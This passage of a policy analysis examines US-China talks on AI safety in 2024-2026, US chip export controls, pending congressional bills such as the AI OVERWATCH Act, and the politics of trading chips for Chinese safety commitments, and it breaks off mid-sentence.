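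*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. There seems to be no published text, and Beijing does not appear to have confirmed Bessent's version. In Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination against the security risks of AI, which is compatible with Bessent's version but much vaguer. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails". This may be a loose description of the same understanding, since the report also says that Trump and Xi didn't go into what superintelligence means.

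Bessent insisted that the understanding had nothing to do with competition. In the same interview, he said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. An administration that sees the lead as a defence has a security reason to keep the chip controls, even if the dialogue goes well.

### What the two governments have committed to

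| Result | Written down? | Confirmed by both governments? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regular AI dialogue | Yes, in separate September texts | Yes | No |
| The incident channel | Yes, in the same texts | Yes, but without details | No |
| A memorandum on military crisis communication | Not yet; the Chinese text promises one | Yes | Not yet concluded |
| Exchange of testing methods | Only in Bessent's prepared remarks | Apparently not | No |
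| Human involvement in military decisions | No published text | Apparently not | No |

The September lists record political promises, with no penalties, inspections or procedure for settling disputes. Either government could abandon the dialogue without breaking a treaty. That is normal for a crisis channel, which works only while both sides find it useful. The lack of enforcement would be a more serious weakness in a promise to limit military AI, because a country could gain an advantage by secretly breaking that promise.

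The table also has no row for limits on what AI companies may build. The governments have not publicly agreed to restrict any model or test for a particular danger, and they have announced no joint rules on biological weapons or loss of human control. Trump had little interest in new rules at home either. At the time of the Washington summit, he said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*).

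### How much did the talks achieve?

Many observers thought the talks achieved very little. Mills quotes Greer as reporting "no specific new AI developments" from the Washington summit. That is hard to reconcile with the announcement of an incident channel, unless Greer was counting only what went beyond the New York proposal. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) said Xi's visit was marked "more by pomp than substance". China listed the AI dialogue as one of eight results, between cooperation against drugs and the arrival of two giant pandas in Atlanta.

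The sceptics can also point out that the two governments kept announcing the same dialogue. They agreed to it in May and established it in September, and in November Bessent promised that another summit would advance it. After six months, the public record shows two days of talks in New York that also covered trade, and a few exchanges between the leaders.

CBS News also reported no major breakthroughs in Washington, but cited analysts who valued the new working groups because they could stop disputes from escalating. Before the talks, Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, told ThePrint that she expected limited results but thought a channel for sharing observations and monitoring AI incidents would be an important start.

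The comparison with 2024 partly supports this more favourable view. The Geneva meeting never led to a second round, whereas the 2026 talks have produced a named forum, put senior officials in charge of it, and given it a specific task, the incident channel. On substance, the Lima statement remains the clearer achievement, because both presidents endorsed specific wording about a particular decision. The 2026 round has done more to keep the two governments talking than to make AI safer, and those talks depend heavily on Bessent and on good relations between the two leaders.

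### What comes next in Miami

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Bessent said he was approaching it with "a very realistic point of view". The known agenda is mostly trade. AsiaOne reports that the leaders will probably have to settle the tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each country and decide what happens to the truce after 10 January 2027.

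Neither government seems to have published an AI agenda for Miami. The obvious remaining tasks are to open the incident channel, define what it covers, and put the military understanding in writing. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might try to build trust by starting with something easy.

CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the new chip limits, the unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington as tests of the improved relations. Export controls will be part of the bargaining over the truce because the pause on the Affiliates Rule also runs out in January.

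## Did refusing to discuss the controls doom the talks?

The refusal probably did not doom the talks. Since Geneva, the two governments have reached several small agreements on AI, and Washington does not appear to have eased its chip controls in exchange for any of them. It is much harder to tell whether those agreements would have come sooner, or gone further, if the US had been willing to negotiate over the controls.

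### Two claims about cause

People who blame the American refusal may mean that no agreement on AI risk was possible without concessions on chips, which is the strong claim. They may also be making the weaker claim that agreement was possible, but the refusal made it slower to reach and less substantial.

If the strong claim is right, we should expect the talks to produce nothing while the controls stay in place, new controls to stop the talks, and any agreement to come only after Washington has eased the controls somewhat. If only the weak claim is right, we should expect the two sides to still reach agreements, but mostly ones that come late, are vague or require little of either side. We should also expect Chinese officials to use up meeting time on the controls, and the talks to go better when Washington eases them.

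Both claims are about Washington's refusal to bargain, whose effects are easy to confuse with those of the controls themselves. Chinese officials who think the US is trying to hold their country back may distrust any American proposal about AI. Putting the controls on the agenda wouldn't remove that distrust unless the US was also prepared to change them. In 2024, Biden and Sullivan did at least answer Chinese complaints about the controls. The refusal was stricter in September 2026, when Greer said the New York talks had excluded the controls altogether. Those talks still led to the incident channel within a week.

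### The meetings compared

| Meeting | State of the chip controls | Did China raise them? | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Tightened seven months earlier | Yes, at length by most accounts | No joint text, no second round |
| Lima, November 2024 | No relief, and more controls weeks away | Yes, Xi did | A statement on human control of nuclear weapons |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Eased for the H200 in January | Apparently not at the leaders' meeting | An agreement to hold talks |
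| New York and Washington, September 2026 | H200 still open to licensing | Not publicly | A regular dialogue and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Tightened three days earlier | Two ministries did beforehand; unclear whether Xi did | An unwritten understanding on military AI, according to Bessent |

The Lima statement is the best evidence against the strong claim, because China joined it while the US was refusing to change the controls. A defender could reply that China gave up very little by joining, but that supports only a narrower claim, that China won't accept limits on its AI industry unless it gets chips in return. The narrower claim may well be true, but nobody has tested it, because the US has not publicly proposed such limits in any of these meetings.

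The alarm over Mythos in the spring of 2026 explains the timing of the new dialogue better than Washington's earlier concession on chips does. A defender could also point out that BIS opened the way for H200 sales in January, before China agreed to the dialogue in May. But Beijing was keeping most of the chips out, and it would be odd for it to reward a concession it had largely declined.

November offers a cleaner test, because the US had just taken away something Chinese companies were using. A few days earlier, Mark MacCarthy had predicted in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* (2026) that the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive would bring tighter controls, including on remote access, but was unlikely to end the AI dialogue. He quoted the opposite view from Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke, who wrote that the scandal had extinguished "already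 faint hopes" for cooperation.

MacCarthy was right about the new controls, and the summit went ahead. The Chinese readout included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). But he also expected technical discussions before the leaders met, and neither government seems to have reported any. The leaders' relationship survived the new controls. The working-level talks on AI may have too, but there is less evidence for that.

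The controls may have given Xi a reason to keep talking. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told China Money Network that Beijing blamed the latest curbs on divisions within the Trump administration. She thought China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls", and that its best chance was to stay close to Trump and the friendlier members of his team. If she is right, walking out of talks in protest would strengthen the officials who want more controls.

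China also passed up an early chance to retaliate when it extended the pause on its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony. The pause was due to expire in late November, and China Money Network saw the deadline as a test of Beijing's restraint.

### Were the talks slower and thinner?

The weak claim fits the record much better. Every result so far is modest, and official talks on AI safety stopped for about two years, according to a September 2026 column republished by Jewish World Review. But other causes could have produced the same delays and modest results.

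Sullivan attributes the delay in reaching the Lima statement to Russia's objections and to the Chinese being "inherently sceptical" of American proposals to reduce risk, not to the chip controls. He helped design the controls, so he may not want to blame them, but his explanation is plausible without them. Most of the two-year gap came after Trump took office, when the new administration had little interest in the dialogue.

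The talks' limited results also have American causes. In May 2026 Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the think tank CSIS, said there was "almost no support" among US policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance. Many of them, he said in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, saw AI as a race only one country could win. Before the Geneva talks, American officials announced that there would be no joint statement, so the lack of one was not much of a failure and should not be blamed on the chip controls.

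In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) says that binding, enforceable agreements are probably impossible for now. He argues that each country will act on AI safety when it believes its own security requires it, whatever the other does. If he is right, a US offer to discuss the controls might have made the Geneva meeting friendlier without producing a much stronger agreement.

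The Busan meeting doesn't fit the weak claim well. Trump and Xi met there in October 2025 and agreed to pause the Affiliates Rule, a real concession on export controls. They also agreed to "work together" on AI, according to The Economist's *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma*. That is vaguer than anything in the Lima statement, which was reached without any easing of the controls. But neither government was making a serious effort on AI safety in Busan, so the meeting shows only that easing a control doesn't automatically improve the result.

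Some invented numbers help to show why modest results are such weak evidence. Suppose a meeting has a 90% chance of a modest result if the refusal is holding the talks back, and an 80% chance if it isn't. Five modest results would then change the odds in favour of the weak claim by a factor of:

(0.9 ÷ 0.8)⁵ ≈ 1.8

Someone who began at 50% would end at about 64%. That is already generous, because it treats five closely connected meetings as independent.

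A result that would be unlikely if a claim were true is much stronger evidence against it. If a statement like Lima's had a 5% chance under the strong claim and a 50% chance otherwise, that one statement would lower someone's confidence in the strong claim from 50% to about 9%.

### What else went wrong in Geneva

The Geneva meeting went worst, and it was also the one where China complained most about the controls. The usual explanation for how it went is that China sent diplomats to meet American technical experts. That would account for the lack of technical detail, but China may have chosen diplomats because of the dispute, since a government that wants to talk about export controls has little reason to send AI researchers.

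The 2026 talks also suggest that expertise mattered less than people assumed. Trade and finance officials led both delegations in New York, so if a shortage of technical experts had doomed Geneva, those talks should have failed too. But the two sides were better matched than in Geneva, and Bessent was proposing an alert system, which officials without technical training can discuss more easily than tests for dangerous abilities. A shortage of experts would matter more if the dialogue moved on to testing.

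China's lower concern about extreme risks, which Sullivan and others recalled, is a stronger explanation than the refusal to discuss the controls. The two governments also wanted different things from the meeting. A Carnegie Endowment fellow told Semafor in May 2024 that Beijing hoped to look like "a responsible power". It could do that by attending, without agreeing to anything.

This had changed considerably by 2026. Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Singer reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found its results similar to his company's. MacCarthy describes a new report on advanced AI safety by a committee of the World Internet Conference, which is affiliated with China's internet regulator. The committee assessed threats in much the same terms as Western researchers. MacCarthy thinks China is ready to take cyberattacks,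 biological weapons and human control of AI seriously, after years of regulating mainly what AI systems may say.

Mythos probably sped up the change. Chinese state media described its "unprecedented cyber-attack capabilities", and Sullivan said in May that China's sense of urgency had risen. Xi's delegates in Geneva had treated runaway AI as an academic worry, but in Shenzhen Xi said the two countries should make sure AI always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), a Russian-language version of the Chinese readout.

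There are reasons not to make too much of this. Sheehan calls research on the safety of the most advanced models a relatively new field in China. The Economist notes that when DeepSeek released its v4 model in April 2026, the accompanying documents left out safeguards common at American labs. It also quotes Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden official, who thinks China's stated worries are a performance meant to make the Americans look bad. Still, Chinese researchers had built tests for extreme risks by 2026, and a government can't run such tests, or discuss how to run them, until somebody in the country has built some.

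Chinese distrust of the stronger side has changed least. Tong Zhao, who studies nuclear arms talks at the Carnegie Endowment, told The Economist that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior counterpart. The article traces some of this wariness to the "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the 19th century. Some people in China also suspect that American labs use safety concerns to control how AI develops, or that sharing safety data is a way to steal Chinese secrets.

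The controls probably did the most damage in Geneva through this distrust. If American delegates ask China to be careful with powerful AI while their government restricts the chips needed to build it, they will seem to be asking China to accept second place. The 2026 agreements may have avoided this problem because they required less of China. An incident channel doesn't limit what China can build, so Beijing can want one that works even if it distrusts American motives.

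The approaching US election also mattered, though probably less. In May 2024, Chinese officials had good reason to concede little to a president who might leave office in eight months. But they agreed to a statement with Biden in Lima even though they knew he was leaving. The election better explains why the Geneva talks had no second round. By 2026 this was no longer an obstacle, because Trump had more than two years left in office.

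Beijing had also become less interested in American chips, which MLex cites as one reason the controls were absent from the May summit. Refusing to discuss the controls therefore probably hurt the US less in 2026 than in 2024, so the success of the later talks doesn't prove that the refusal did no harm in Geneva.

### When China does suspend talks

China has a record of halting talks on one subject because of a dispute about another. In August 2022 it suspended climate talks with the US after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. It also suspended cooperation against drugs and cancelled several military meetings. Biden and Xi agreed in Bali that November to resume the climate talks, although The Economist says the suspension "ended" them. China returned to the talks five weeks after the US introduced its first country-wide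 chip controls, without any relief from those controls.

In July 2024, two months after Geneva, China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States. The two countries had held only one round, in November 2023. The Chinese Foreign Ministry blamed continuing US arms sales to Taiwan and said the US had to respect China's core interests before the talks could continue. Even so, China joined the Lima statement on AI and nuclear weapons in November 2024. The arms control talks had still not resumed when Biden left office in January 2025.

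| Talks | Suspended | Trigger | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | August 2022 | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | The presidents agreed to resume after about three months |
| Nuclear arms control | July 2024 | US arms sales to Taiwan | No resumption under Biden |

In both cases, China made its precondition public when the Foreign Ministry announced the suspension and named the cause. The ministry did nothing similar for the AI talks, either after Geneva or after the chip controls of December 2024. China responded to those controls within a day by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US. It seems to prefer answering technology restrictions with its own restrictions and to reserve the suspension of talks for disputes over Taiwan.

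Xi's remarks in Shenzhen fit this pattern. According to the readout, he warned of serious upheaval in the relationship if the US mishandled Taiwan, but attached no such warning to his remarks on AI. A large arms sale to Taiwan may therefore threaten the AI dialogue more than another chip rule would.

However, the dialogue is newly vulnerable to trade disputes. China's Ministry of Commerce said the New York session took place under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). In November, the same ministry threatened countermeasures over remote access. If it broke off the trade consultations because of chip controls, the AI dialogue could stop too, even if Beijing did not intend to punish the US over AI safety. But both governments need the trade talks, which gives the AI dialogue some protection that the Geneva talks lacked.

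### The limits of five meetings

There is no known case of the US offering China chips in exchange for a safety commitment and China replying, so nobody can measure how much the refusal to discuss the controls hurt the talks. The meetings that took place don't show whether China would have accepted detailed testing of its models in 2024 in return for a few hundred thousand H100s, or would have taken the chips and kept its promises vague.

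Between 2024 and 2026, the US got a new president who liked dealing with Xi personally, China discovered how much pressure it could apply with rare earths, AI models became far more dangerous, and Washington eased some controls while tightening others. Any of these changes could explain why the later talks went better, and five meetings are too few to separate their effects.

China's private motives are also unknown. It may have held back a useful proposal because Washington had refused to negotiate over the controls, and such a decision would leave no public trace. Most of what is known about the Geneva talks comes from American officials, who could hear Chinese complaints about the controls but not what the Chinese delegation was allowed to offer if Washington had been willing to negotiate.

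## Who in Washington could offer the controls, and who could stop it?

In early December 2026, President Trump can still ease most of the chip controls without a vote in Congress, but that may change within weeks. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders have agreed to add three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, and that one of them would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. For chipmaking tools, Washington would also need allied governments' help.

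### What a president can do alone

Under the Export Control Reform Act, a president who wanted to offer China more chips could tell BIS to approve more licences, review applications more leniently, raise the performance limits or withdraw a rule. BIS does not normally publish individual licences, so approving more of them would not require an announcement.

Such changes can be quick, as the H200 decision showed, and BIS can drop even a very large rule at once. In the last week of Biden's presidency, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided countries into three groups and limited the computing power that most of them could import. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, and Congress voted on neither decision.

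The Departments of Defense, State and Energy review licence applications alongside Commerce, and they can take a disagreement as far as the president. The committee that maintains the Entity List must agree unanimously before it removes a company. These procedures could slow an offer that officials made on their own initiative, but they would hardly stop a president who had decided to make one, because the heads of all these departments work for him.

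The president also would not need Congress's approval for China's side of the bargain, as long as China made a political promise like those of September 2026. A formal treaty would need the consent of two thirds of the Senate.

Congress has no right to review a chip licence before BIS issues it. To reverse a decision, it would have to pass a law, which the president could veto. Overriding the veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes.

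Congress can quickly make an offer politically damaging. The Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls, has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December, according to Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*. Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami in the same week or close to it, so senators would question any new promise about chips almost immediately.

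### What both parties have said and voted for

Restricting China's access to AI chips was a central aim of US technology policy from Trump's first term through Biden's, according to the legal affairs site Lawfare. It quotes Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, who called China's lack of advanced chips the "central bottleneck" keeping it from overtaking the US in AI.

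Members of Congress began trying to write this policy into law well before the 2026 summits. In October 2025 the Senate passed its version of the defence bill by 77 votes to 20, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025). It included the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers fill American orders before selling to China (the news site Briefly's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*). Senators were voting on the whole defence bill, so the 77 votes are a poor measure of support for chip controls. Negotiators then left the act out of the final bill, as MeriTalk reported.

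Trump's approval of the H200 that December prompted more direct opposition. Ten days later, Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act with six other Republicans, including John Moolenaar and Rick Crawford (U.S. Congress, *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports and Restrictions on Weaponizable Advanced Technology*, 2025). Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote a rival bill with 13 other Democrats to prohibit sales of the most advanced AI chips to "countries of concern" (bill text, U.S. Congress).

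Republicans and Democrats had written separate bills, but committee members from both parties soon backed the same one. On 21 January 2026, almost four months before the Beijing summit, they approved a version of Mast's bill that would also ban Blackwell sales to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026). By mid-July the committee had advanced versions of all three bills now attached to the defence bill, with "significant bipartisan support", according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Sen. Jim Banks.

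The language was stronger still on 3 December, when the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said the "door must be slammed shut" on advanced chips going to China and the key thrown away. He said members of the two parties were "of one mind" on national security. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she had not met a single American in either party who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI technology against the US. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) contains both opening statements.

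Scott and Warren want different things from AI policy. Scott described a race that will have a winner, while Warren called for an end to "unlimited development" of AI. They can agree on chips because restricting China's access serves both aims.

### Objections to a trade, a chip or a price

Some people would reject almost any sale of chips to China. MacCarthy reports that Nicholas Burns, Biden's ambassador to China, wants a "complete ban" on selling it advanced semiconductors. Warren summarised the three bills similarly: "Don't send chips to China, don't send equipment to make those chips to China". Neither of them makes an exception for a better offer from China. Geoffrey Gertz, who criticised the London trade deal, objected to bargaining over export controls at all.

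Mast's objection is narrower. His original bill covered chips at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025), but it would have let Congress review their sale without banning it. He also praised Trump as "beyond wise" for keeping Blackwell chips and ASML's best machines from China, according to *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China*. Someone with this view could accept sales of older chips on good terms but oppose sales of the best ones whatever China offered.

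Supporters of the GAIN AI Act had another complaint, about who should get chips first. Under their bill, a sale to China could be acceptable once American customers had theirs.

Members of Congress made these statements about sales that Trump had approved for revenue, minerals or commercial advantage, not about trading chips for commitments on AI safety. Some might be more open to an exchange that reduced the risk of a catastrophe. But lawmakers who distrust a sale that pays the Treasury 25% would probably be more wary of trading chips for a Chinese promise that American officials could not easily check. The consensus is therefore strong evidence that Congress would resist an offer of Blackwell chips, but weaker evidence that it would resist a small offer of older ones.

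### What the four bills would change

The AI OVERWATCH Act would take the most power from the president. For advanced chips it doesn't ban, it copies the process Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. The Commerce Department would send each proposed licence to Congress, which would have 30 days to block it by enacting a joint resolution of disapproval, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill.

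To block a deal the president has made, Congress would have to enact a joint resolution, which he could veto like any other bill. Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way. In 2019 it passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override him. If Trump agreed in Miami to license another 100,000 H200s, the new law would give Congress notice, a month's delay and a public vote, but probably not the power to stop the sale.

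The Blackwell ban is much stronger because it would stay in force without further action by Congress. If Trump signed the defence bill in late December 2026, the ban would last until at least June 2028, when he would have about seven months left in office. To keep a promise of Blackwell chips before then, he would need a new law, and Chinese negotiators would have good reason to doubt that he could get one.

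The bill's original version would also have ended existing authorisations and restricted general licences, which cover many sales at once, according to Digital Policy Alert. If these provisions survived the negotiations, companies that already hold H200 licences might have to apply again. Supporters, including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, say the bill would speed up exports to trusted allies (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*).

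The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Inspectors could visit the data centre, the company could attest that it still had the chips, or the chips could send a signal that could be used to work out their location, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

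A president could still offer chips that are tracked, and tracking might help him defend the offer at home, because officials could check that the chips had stayed with the approved buyer. But it could make the offer less attractive to Beijing, because a chip that reports its location is unlikely to reassure anyone there who already fears hidden "backdoors".

The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Allied governments would have 150 days to align their controls with those of the US. An earlier draft would have banned servicing restricted tools in China, but negotiators softened it so that ASML would need US permission instead. That change leaves the president something to offer China, because the US could grant servicing permits.

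The Remote Access Security Act would give the executive branch more power, whereas the AI OVERWATCH Act would reduce it. Export law was written for things that cross borders, but a Chinese company renting a chip in Malaysia receives only the results of its calculations. BIS got around this in November by regulating the supply of chips to the data centre. The Remote Access Security Act would also let the Commerce Department regulate the renting itself. A president could use that authority to tighten the controls and later offer to relax them.

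| Possible offer to China | What the president can do now | If the bills pass as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell chips | Change the BIS rule | Nothing for at least 18 months without a new law |
| More H200s | Approve licences case by case | Approve them after a 30-day wait |
| Rented chips abroad | Relax the November 2026 rule | Probably less, because AI OVERWATCH also targets remote access |
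| Chipmaking tools | Ease US rules, though allied rules remain | Less for new tools; servicing permits remain possible |
| A longer pause in the Affiliates Rule | Extend it by BIS notice | No reported change |

Even after all this, the president would still have a lot to bargain with. He could no longer offer the newest chips or some of the tools, but none of the reported terms would stop him from promising not to add new restrictions, which Beijing has lately objected to most.

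### The defence bill in December

None of the four bills had become law by 4 December 2026. Three depend on the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual bill that sets military policy and authorises defence spending. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers often attach measures to it that might not get a vote on their own.

In July, Republican Senator Jim Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the defence bill, and the Chip Security and MATCH Acts were also included (WBIW, 2026, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*). Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The House passed its own version that month by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion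 defense bill*). The two chambers then had to negotiate a common text.

House and Senate leaders agreed to include the chip measures in the defense bill, and Tim Scott gave the last approval they needed on 3 December. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a Politico report that described this as the first time he had signalled support for the measures. A day later, Congress had not released the final text and neither chamber had voted on it.

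The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, but the Senate had not taken it up by mid-November. The bill will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Faisal reports that the negotiated AI OVERWATCH Act contains language on remote access backed by Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, so part of the idea may become law anyway.

Attaching the measures to the defence bill makes them harder to veto, because Trump would have to reject the military's whole authorisation to stop a ban on Blackwell sales. He vetoed a defence bill over unrelated provisions in December 2020, and Congress overrode him. But the new measures could still be dropped before the bill reaches him. The GAIN AI Act also passed the Senate inside a defence bill, and it was removed from the final version after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House backing.

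Huang's troubles have made a repeat less likely. He resigned on 12 November amid reports of affairs, one with a woman US officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November. Trump cited an assurance from the attorney general that officials had no evidence Huang had broken the law (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Huang says he never gave the woman sensitive or confidential information.

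These bills had been in the Senate's version since July, before the scandal, but the scandal made them more awkward to oppose. MacCarthy wrote the day after the resignation that it had allowed a bipartisan consensus for tighter controls "to reassert itself". The House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported the measures, and the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, apparently did too. Huang's return then gave critics a new grievance. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) reports that Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said the administration's rush to reinstate Huang "underscores the need for Congress to act". By the end of the month, lawmakers in both parties were calling for tougher limits, according to *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026).

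The midterm elections of 3 November matter less to these votes, because the outgoing Congress is finishing the defence bill and the newly elected members take their seats in January. A change of majority in the House would not remove the support for tighter controls, since Jeffries and Johnson are on the same side. But if Congress dropped the measures from the bill, their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the new Congress.

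### Nvidia and other opponents

Nvidia and AMD spent part of September lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). Warren objected that corporate profits could override national security and pressed Trump to confirm that Huang would not take part in the negotiations.

By December Nvidia's public position was milder. Huang (2026) argued in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, that the US is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. He said the US should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. That would still allow sales to China, but of older chips and in smaller numbers. He also said the government sets policy and Nvidia's job is to comply.

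Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose his earlier bill, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang may have changed his mind, or concluded that he could not win this fight while Congress was investigating Nvidia.

Nvidia has also been more positive about tracking chips in private, according to one congressman. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives responded to the idea with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. Foster's account has some support, because Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can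 track processors. On 30 November the company said it would require specialist cloud companies outside the US to use it.

The AI industry is divided over the controls. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in January that shipping chips like the H200 to China would be "a big mistake" and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would benefit from their shortage of compute, just as Nvidia would benefit from selling them the chips to end it.

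Some conservatives also oppose the bills. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) wanted Congress to pass the defence bill without the chip provisions, to avoid harming the industry. In January the activist Laura Loomer called the AI OVERWATCH Act "pro-China sabotage disguised as oversight". David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, endorsed a post claiming that Amodei had hired former Biden staff to push the issue. Their quarrel was at least partly about who should control the policy, since Congress would be taking a power from a Republican president.

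The more basic criticism is that the controls no longer achieve much. MacCarthy calls them "a policy of the past". He argues that Beijing already avoids American chips because Washington could cut off the supply at any time, and that the controls only help the Chinese government push its companies towards self-sufficiency. Beijing's refusal to admit most of the H200s supports the first claim. But the high prices Chinese companies pay for Nvidia's servers suggest that the controls still have some effect.

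If this criticism is right and the controls are nearly worthless, Washington would lose little by giving them up, but it should not expect Beijing to offer much in exchange.

### Treasury, Commerce and the president

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the AI dialogue with China, but BIS, which licenses chip exports, is part of Lutnick's Commerce Department. Bessent could not offer a chip licence without Commerce, and Lutnick has no obvious part in the AI dialogue. An offer would need both men's agreement, or an order from Trump to both.

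Press reports describe a split between Commerce and Treasury, but there is little public evidence for it. MacCarthy mentions Lutnick's "reported reservations" about tightening the controls in November. That would fit his defence of the H20 sales in 2025, but Commerce still went ahead with the rule on remote access, and Bessent defended it. Both men have defended chip sales at one time and restrictions at another, so neither department can be relied on to support an exchange.

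Trump's own preferences matter more. He took credit for Huang's return, telling CNBC that "my intervention was very important", and his administration assured Nvidia that it had no security concerns about the decision. In the same month he authorised a crackdown on companies suspected of diverting Nvidia's chips to China. He also told Nvidia to keep investigating its own compliance with export controls. He seems willing to sell chips he regards as second-best and to punish people who get the best ones illegally. That leaves room for an offer, but he has given no public sign of considering one for the sake of AI safety.

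### Why an offer on tools needs the allies

Washington can let Nvidia sell a chip without another government's approval, but ASML also needs a Dutch export licence to sell a lithography machine. Tokyo Electron is likewise subject to Japan's export rules. If Trump promised Xi a few immersion lithography machines in return for limits on dangerous AI models, the Netherlands could refuse to license the exports.

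The US also spent years persuading these governments to restrict their own companies. They might reasonably object if Washington then traded those restrictions for something it wanted from China, especially if American toolmakers benefited from the reopened market. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year, so the Dutch would have a commercial reason to agree to ease the restrictions. They would also have a reason to resist the next American request for a ban, because Washington would have bargained away the last one.

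High-bandwidth memory is the easiest manufacturing input for the president to offer, and in 2026 it is also the one Huawei needs most. Its main suppliers are South Korean, but BIS restricts their sales to China through the foreign direct product rule, and it could relax those restrictions without South Korea's approval.

The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to align their controls. If they did, China could no longer count on buying from one country what another refused to sell, and relief on tools would be worth more to Beijing. But several governments would then have to loosen their rules together to provide it. If the allies did not align, Washington would presumably apply its own rules to their companies. A president could later lift those rules without the allies, but only within whatever limits Congress had written into the act.

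## Would trading the controls for safety commitments be wise?

Even if the chip measures in the defence bill become law, a president could still offer China older chips, or a promise not to add new controls, in return for safety commitments. American analysts disagree about whether such a trade would make anyone safer. Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, would consider one. Mark MacCarthy, Carl Schonander, Scott Singer and Chris McGuire all reject the idea, though they disagree about much else, including whether the controls still work.

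### When an offer would pay

Suppose that in a chips-for-safety exchange China promises to handle dangerous AI models carefully, for example by testing them before release and keeping the worst ones off the open internet. The offer pays for the US if:

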